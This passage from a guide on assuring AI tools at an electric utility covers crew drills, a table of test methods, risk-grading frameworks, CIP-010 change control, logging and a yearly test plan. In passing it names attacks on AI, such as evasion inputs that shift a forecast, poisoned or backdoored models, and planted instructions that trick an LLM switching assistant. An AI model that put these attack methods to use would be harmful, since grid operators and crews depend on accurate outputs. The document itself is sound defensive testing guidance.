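| 16:00 | A past winter evening, with the usual screens and calls | How often anyone compares the forecast with measured demand |
| 16:30 | The forecast starts to fall short of demand, by 1 MW more each minute; the alarm stays silent | When someone first questions the forecast |
| 17:10, if nobody has | A neighbouring grid operator calls to ask why the utility's reserves are low | Whether the crew needed this hint |
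| Once someone questions the forecast | The operations manager does not answer the phone | Who decides to switch off the AI, and how long that takes |
| Once the AI is off | The conventional forecasting program will not start | Time until a forecast made by hand is in use, and its errors until 19:30 |
| 18:00 | The crew calls the supplier's real support line | Time until someone who could diagnose the fault answers |
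| 19:30 | The facilitator offers a repaired model without test results | Whether the crew refuses to use it |

The utility has 50 MW in reserve, and the shortfall grows by 1 MW a minute while the bad forecast is in use. The crew therefore has until 17:20 to replace it with a better one before the reserves run out.

Suppose a crew questions the forecast at 17:00, gets permission to switch off the AI at 17:12, and has its own forecast in use at 17:18. By then the shortfall has reached 48 MW, and reserves are two minutes from running out. The crew spent 12 of its 18 minutes looking for someone with the authority to decide. If the supervisor could make that decision alone in two minutes, the new forecast would be in use at 17:08, with 12 minutes to spare. The utility could make this change by rewriting one procedure, but a technical test would not have revealed the need for it.

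Observers should record the largest error in the manual forecasts as well as the average, because reserves cover only 50 MW. They should also note whether the dispatchers neglected other work while forecasting.

If the AI is wrong in every drill, staff may learn to reject it whenever it surprises them. Some sessions should include a forecast that looks wrong but is right. For example, forecast demand might jump by 40 MW because a factory is about to restart, and the crew's messages would include a notice from the factory. A crew that overrides this forecast without checking would leave the utility 40 MW short.

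One crew's result is weak evidence about the others. If the utility has six crews and five notice the fault without a hint, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Crews also talk to each other, so the facilitator should change the fault, the time of day and which manager is absent between sessions. The crews' times and the reasons for each delay will usually be more useful than the pass rate. For example, if four of the six crews lose ten minutes looking for someone who can authorise the switch, the utility knows it needs to fix the authorisation process.

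## Choosing tests and deciding when to repeat them

A crew drill shows how dispatchers respond to a bad forecast, but not how easily an attacker could cause one. Each kind of test leaves gaps like this, and the example utility doesn't have the staff to run every test on every AI system, so it has to choose. In the table, a low cost means days of staff time, medium means weeks, and high means months or an outside laboratory. These ratings are rough judgements.

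| Question | Suitable test | Evidence it gives | What it cannot show | Who can run it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI do we use? | Several searches, compared | A list, and a rough minimum for the total | Tools that no search could find | IT and OT staff | Low |
| Would we stop staff sharing grid data? | Dummy data sent by each route | Share blocked, noticed and reported | How often staff really do it | IT security | Low |
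| Can false inputs mislead a model? | Evasion test | The largest error the search found | The true worst case | Specialists, a laboratory or the supplier | Medium |
| Has someone poisoned the model? | Data tracing; comparison with an independent model | Suspect data or unexplained differences | That no backdoor exists | The utility; the supplier for retraining | Medium to high |
| Does the model leak its training data? | Membership and extraction tests | Share of records a tester can identify | Leaks by methods nobody tried | The supplier or specialists | Medium |
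| Can an LLM assistant be tricked, or invent facts? | Planted instructions; requests with no answer | Failure rate at each control | Resistance to attacks nobody tried | A red team | Medium |
| Would an error cut off customers? | Grid simulation with and without the attack | Unserved energy | Effects the simulation leaves out | Grid engineers or a laboratory | Medium; high with real equipment |
| Can we carry on without the AI? | Fault injection and rollback | Times to detect, fall back and restore | Faults nobody thought of | The utility's engineers | Low to medium |
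| Would a crew notice and take over? | Simulator drill | Response times and reasons for delay | How crews act when not expecting trouble | Training staff | Medium |

Some tests depend on others. The utility has to find an AI tool before it can test the tool against attacks. A grid simulation needs realistic bad forecasts, which an evasion test can supply. Tests of an assistant also need logs of its tool calls.

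A fallback test has few prerequisites and is useful whatever caused the failure. Suppose the forecaster fails ten times in five years: six times from faulty data feeds, three times from supplier outages and once from an attack. Making the model more resistant to attacks would help with only one of these failures, while a good fallback would help with all ten if someone noticed each failure in time.

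### How deeply to test each system

How thoroughly an AI is tested should depend on the worst harm a wrong output could cause and on the AI's authority, meaning how far its output can go before a person or a reliable software check could stop it. A human reviewer counts as a check only if tests have shown that the reviewer catches errors.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed grading. It sorts uses of AI in the power sector into four levels of consequence: low, moderate, high and highest. Each level is defined partly by how much authority the AI has, from low, where people make the decisions and use AI only for information, to highest, where AI controls the grid too quickly for anyone to check its decisions first.

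The workbook puts load forecasting at the moderate level because people have hours or days to review a forecast. That fits the example utility's day-ahead forecaster, but not the version that adjusts power stations every five minutes. The switching assistant could fit either the low or the high level. The workbook puts software that optimises switching sequences for planned work at the low level, and an outage management system that calculates switching sequences at the high level, partly because an error could endanger staff. The assistant's drafts are for planned work, but a missing earthing step is as deadly there as it is during an outage.

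Jones and colleagues also provide a score, for which the company rates nine kinds of harm, including injury, lost supply and damaged equipment, from 0 to 5 and adds up the ratings. A total of 0–15 is low risk, 16–30 medium and 31–45 high, and only medium and high totals require a deeper analysis. Adding the ratings can hide a severe danger. A system rated 5 for safety and 1 for each of the other eight harms totals 13, which is low, while a system rated 2 for everything totals 18, which is medium. The company should therefore also look at the highest single rating, and do the deeper analysis for any system rated 4 or 5 for safety.

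The International Society of Automation's briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) grades systems by how critical the controlled equipment is and by whether the AI is generative. A working group made up largely of equipment suppliers supported the research, and the briefing is not the society's official position. For equipment of high or medium criticality, generative AI may only advise a person, while classical machine learning may act alone. Both kinds of AI need red-teaming at these levels. For equipment of low criticality, generative AI may take limited actions by itself after extensive testing, and classical machine learning needs only the industry's usual tests.

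This is the only published grading that links each level to a kind of test, but its leniency towards machine learning is hard to justify. The briefing's reason is that machine learning can be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. But the simple load formula in the evasion example is also deterministic, and small false inputs could still shift its forecast by 24 MW. In one of the briefing's invented incidents, a wrong machine-learning forecast leads an operator to overload a line that supplies a vehicle charging station. The levels also follow NERC's categories of impact on the grid, so a tool that endangers one crew but not the wider grid would probably be in the lowest level.

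DNV, which sells assurance services, takes a different approach in its May 2026 position paper. *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* defines digital trust as justified confidence that a system will behave predictably, stay under control and serve the public interest throughout its life. The paper's announcement, *Digital trust key to scaling artificial intelligence safely in energy networks*, calls for assurance in live operation as well as in testing. According to OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital*, DNV also wants people to be able to override the AI, and regulators to organise continuous checks on systems that adapt. The public summaries contain no levels or scores, so they are more useful for deciding when to retest than how deeply to test.

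| System | Cognito level | Level in the automation society's briefing | Sensible depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecaster, reviewed by a planner | Moderate | Probably lowest | Yearly fallback test and evasion search |
| Five-minute forecaster that drives dispatch | Moderate, though the reasons do not fit | High or medium, depending on the dispatch system | Thorough evasion search, corrupted data feeds and crew drills before use |
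| Switching assistant | Low or high | Probably lowest | Faulty plans and planted instructions before use, with retests after updates |

### Why a test result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. Suppose the utility retrains its load forecaster after a hot summer, and the weight on temperature rises from 8 to 10 MW per °C. This raises the worst shift from small false inputs from 24 to 26 MW. If the forecast was already 16 MW too low, the total shortfall would be 42 MW instead of 40, and the old result would be wrong even though nobody had changed the code.

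| What changes | How the utility would find out | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Notice required by contract; fixed requests run every night | Saved test cases, then the full test if results get worse |
| The utility retrains the model | Its own schedule | Accuracy tests and the evasion search |
| Demand or weather patterns shift | Average error over several weeks | Accuracy tests of the AI and its fallback |
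| Someone adds a tool or permission | Review of account permissions | The grading, then tests of everything the AI can now do |
| Researchers publish a new attack | A named person who follows security research | That attack, with all the usual controls in place |
| Staff or procedures change | Training records | The crew drill and the test of reviewers |

Giving an AI system a new permission can be a stronger reason to repeat tests than changing its model. If the switching assistant is allowed to email crews, a faulty draft could reach them before an engineer has seen it. The earlier tests were designed on the assumption that an engineer would always see the draft first.

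If the supplier updates its LLM each month, a full retest after every update would cost too much. The utility can instead save 100 varied requests and run them on each new version, using conventional software to check the drafts. If the new version makes a mistake in 1 draft in 50, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. If it makes a mistake in 1 draft in 200, the chance is only 39%, so this test can easily miss an update that is slightly worse than the last.

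When checking the LLM's responses to the nightly requests, the utility should compare the steps in each plan, not the exact words, because an LLM's wording varies even when nobody has updated it. A contract that lets the utility stay on the old version until it has tested the new one is better than relying on these checks. Some changes will still go unnoticed, so the utility should repeat the main tests at least once a year.

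### Whether CIP-010 would catch a model update

NERC's standard CIP-010 already requires North American utilities to manage changes to important control systems. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without affecting the baseline that the standard requires.

The standard's wording supports this. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a marked-up draft of the next version, includes the current text. The baseline is a record of each system's operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. A utility must authorise any change from the baseline and check that the change has not weakened the system's security controls. A supplier can update a model on its own computers without changing anything in the utility's record.

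If the model runs on the utility's computers as part of a covered system, a new software version would count as a change. It is less clear whether a new file of weights under the same version number would count, because the list does not mention models. Even when an update counts as a change, the required check covers security controls such as ports and passwords, so an update that made the switching assistant omit earthing steps could pass.

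The next version will not close this gap. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it in March 2026, mainly to accommodate virtual machines, which change too often for a fixed baseline. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and the new version becomes compulsory at the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later. That works out as 1 July 2028, although Troutman Energy Report gives 1 April. Companies can adopt the new version earlier. It replaces the baseline list with a requirement to authorise changes that alter how security controls behave. An update that only changes a forecast or a switching plan would not need authorisation under this requirement, though an update to an AI tool that blocks malicious code arguably would, because the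 tool is itself a security control.

Most hosted models probably fall outside CIP-010, which covers only systems with a high or medium impact on the grid, and the equipment that protects those systems. A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, points out that the current security standards don't mention the cloud, and argues that cloud providers can't supply the evidence CIP-010 requires. Utilities therefore hesitate to put covered systems in the cloud.

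NERC is considering a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud and other third-party services, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America, reports in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* that comments overwhelmingly supported the idea and included calls for field trials. These standards might eventually cover hosted models, but a utility needs its own process now. Ampyx Cyber suggests tracking changes to models, prompts, data sources, integrations, permissions and supplier features. That would make a good AI baseline, including for tools that CIP-010 doesn't cover.

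### Logs for reconstructing what happened

To reconstruct what an AI system read and did, a utility needs more than the final answer. As Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains, AI systems are hard to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on models that can give different answers to the same request. For each switching plan, the utility should keep:

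- the engineer's request, the standing instructions and the exact text of every document the assistant read
- the model version, its settings, and the tools and permissions it had at the time
- every tool call, with the values sent and the result, and every message sent outside the system
- the draft, the result of the software check, and the name of the engineer who approved it, with any edits

Ampyx Cyber also recommends logging suppliers' actions and changes in privileges. For the forecaster, the utility needs the input readings, the model version, the forecast, and a record of which programs used that forecast.

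Keeping a forecaster's inputs rarely takes much storage. A forecaster that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 forecasts a year. If each uses 170 numbers of eight bytes, a year of inputs takes up about 143 megabytes. Getting the records is harder when the supplier hosts the model. Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* points out that, under EU law, the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. The contract should therefore require the supplier to hand over its logs promptly.

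Logs of what an assistant read can also contain network diagrams and relay settings. Mejia explains in *Grid Transformation* that NERC's rules on protecting such information and controlling access to it may apply if the utility keeps it in the cloud. The utility should store the logs separately, where neither the AI nor its ordinary users can alter them.

Investigators can test a suspected cause of an LLM's error by replaying the request. This is useful because even complete logs don't directly show why an LLM did something, and its own explanation may be wrong. Suppose a plan omitted the earthing step and investigators suspect that a maintenance report caused the omission. They run the request 40 times with the report and 40 times without it, on the same model version. If 9 of the plans produced with the report omit the step and none of the others do, the report is very probably the cause.

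### A one-year plan for the example utility

The example utility starts in January with two known AI systems, a day-ahead forecaster and a switching assistant that its engineers already use. The staff-day figures are invented but plausible.

| When | Work | Staff days | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Name an owner for each system, decide who may switch it off, and turn on the logs | 10 | Later tests need all three |
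| January–February | Submit 300 faulty switching plans to the software check | 15 | A missed step could kill someone |
| January–March | Search for unknown AI in three ways | 30 | The utility can't test tools it hasn't found |
| March | Shut down an isolated copy of the forecaster, then corrupt its data feed | 20 | The fallback helps whatever the cause |
| April | Grade every tool found and revise the plan | 5 | The search may reveal a greater danger |
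| May–June | Test the assistant with planted instructions and missing records | 35 | The logs and software check are ready |
| July–August | Search for inputs that mislead the forecaster; start comparing it with an independent model | 35 | The March test has shown whether the fallback works |
| September | Simulate the worst of those inputs on the grid | 20 | It needs the August results |
| October | Run simulator drills with all six crews | 30 | The drills can use realistic faults and a tested fallback |
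| November | Try to get dummy data past the controls on shadow AI | 10 | Staff have had time to move to approved tools |
| December | Reconstruct one plan and one forecast from the logs | 10 | There is a year of records to sample |
| All year | Retest after updates and other changes | 40 | Suppliers set their own timetable |

The total is 260 days, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. Specialists would probably have to run the evasion search and the tests with planted instructions, which would add to the cost.

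The tests with faulty plans come early because they check the main safeguard against the worst harm. If the software accepts even one plan without an earthing step, the utility should stop using the assistant until it has fixed the check. The attacks on the forecaster can wait until summer because a planner reviews its forecasts and reserves can cover many errors. Before using the five-minute version, the utility would have to finish the evasion search, the fallback test and the crew drills.

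The April review could change the plan for the rest of the year. If the search finds that an agent on a protection engineer's laptop can access relay settings, the utility should remove that access immediately and test the agent before testing the forecaster. If money runs out after April, the utility will have spent 80 days, plus any retests. It will have found most of the AI it uses and will know whether its fallback works and whether its software catches dangerous plans.
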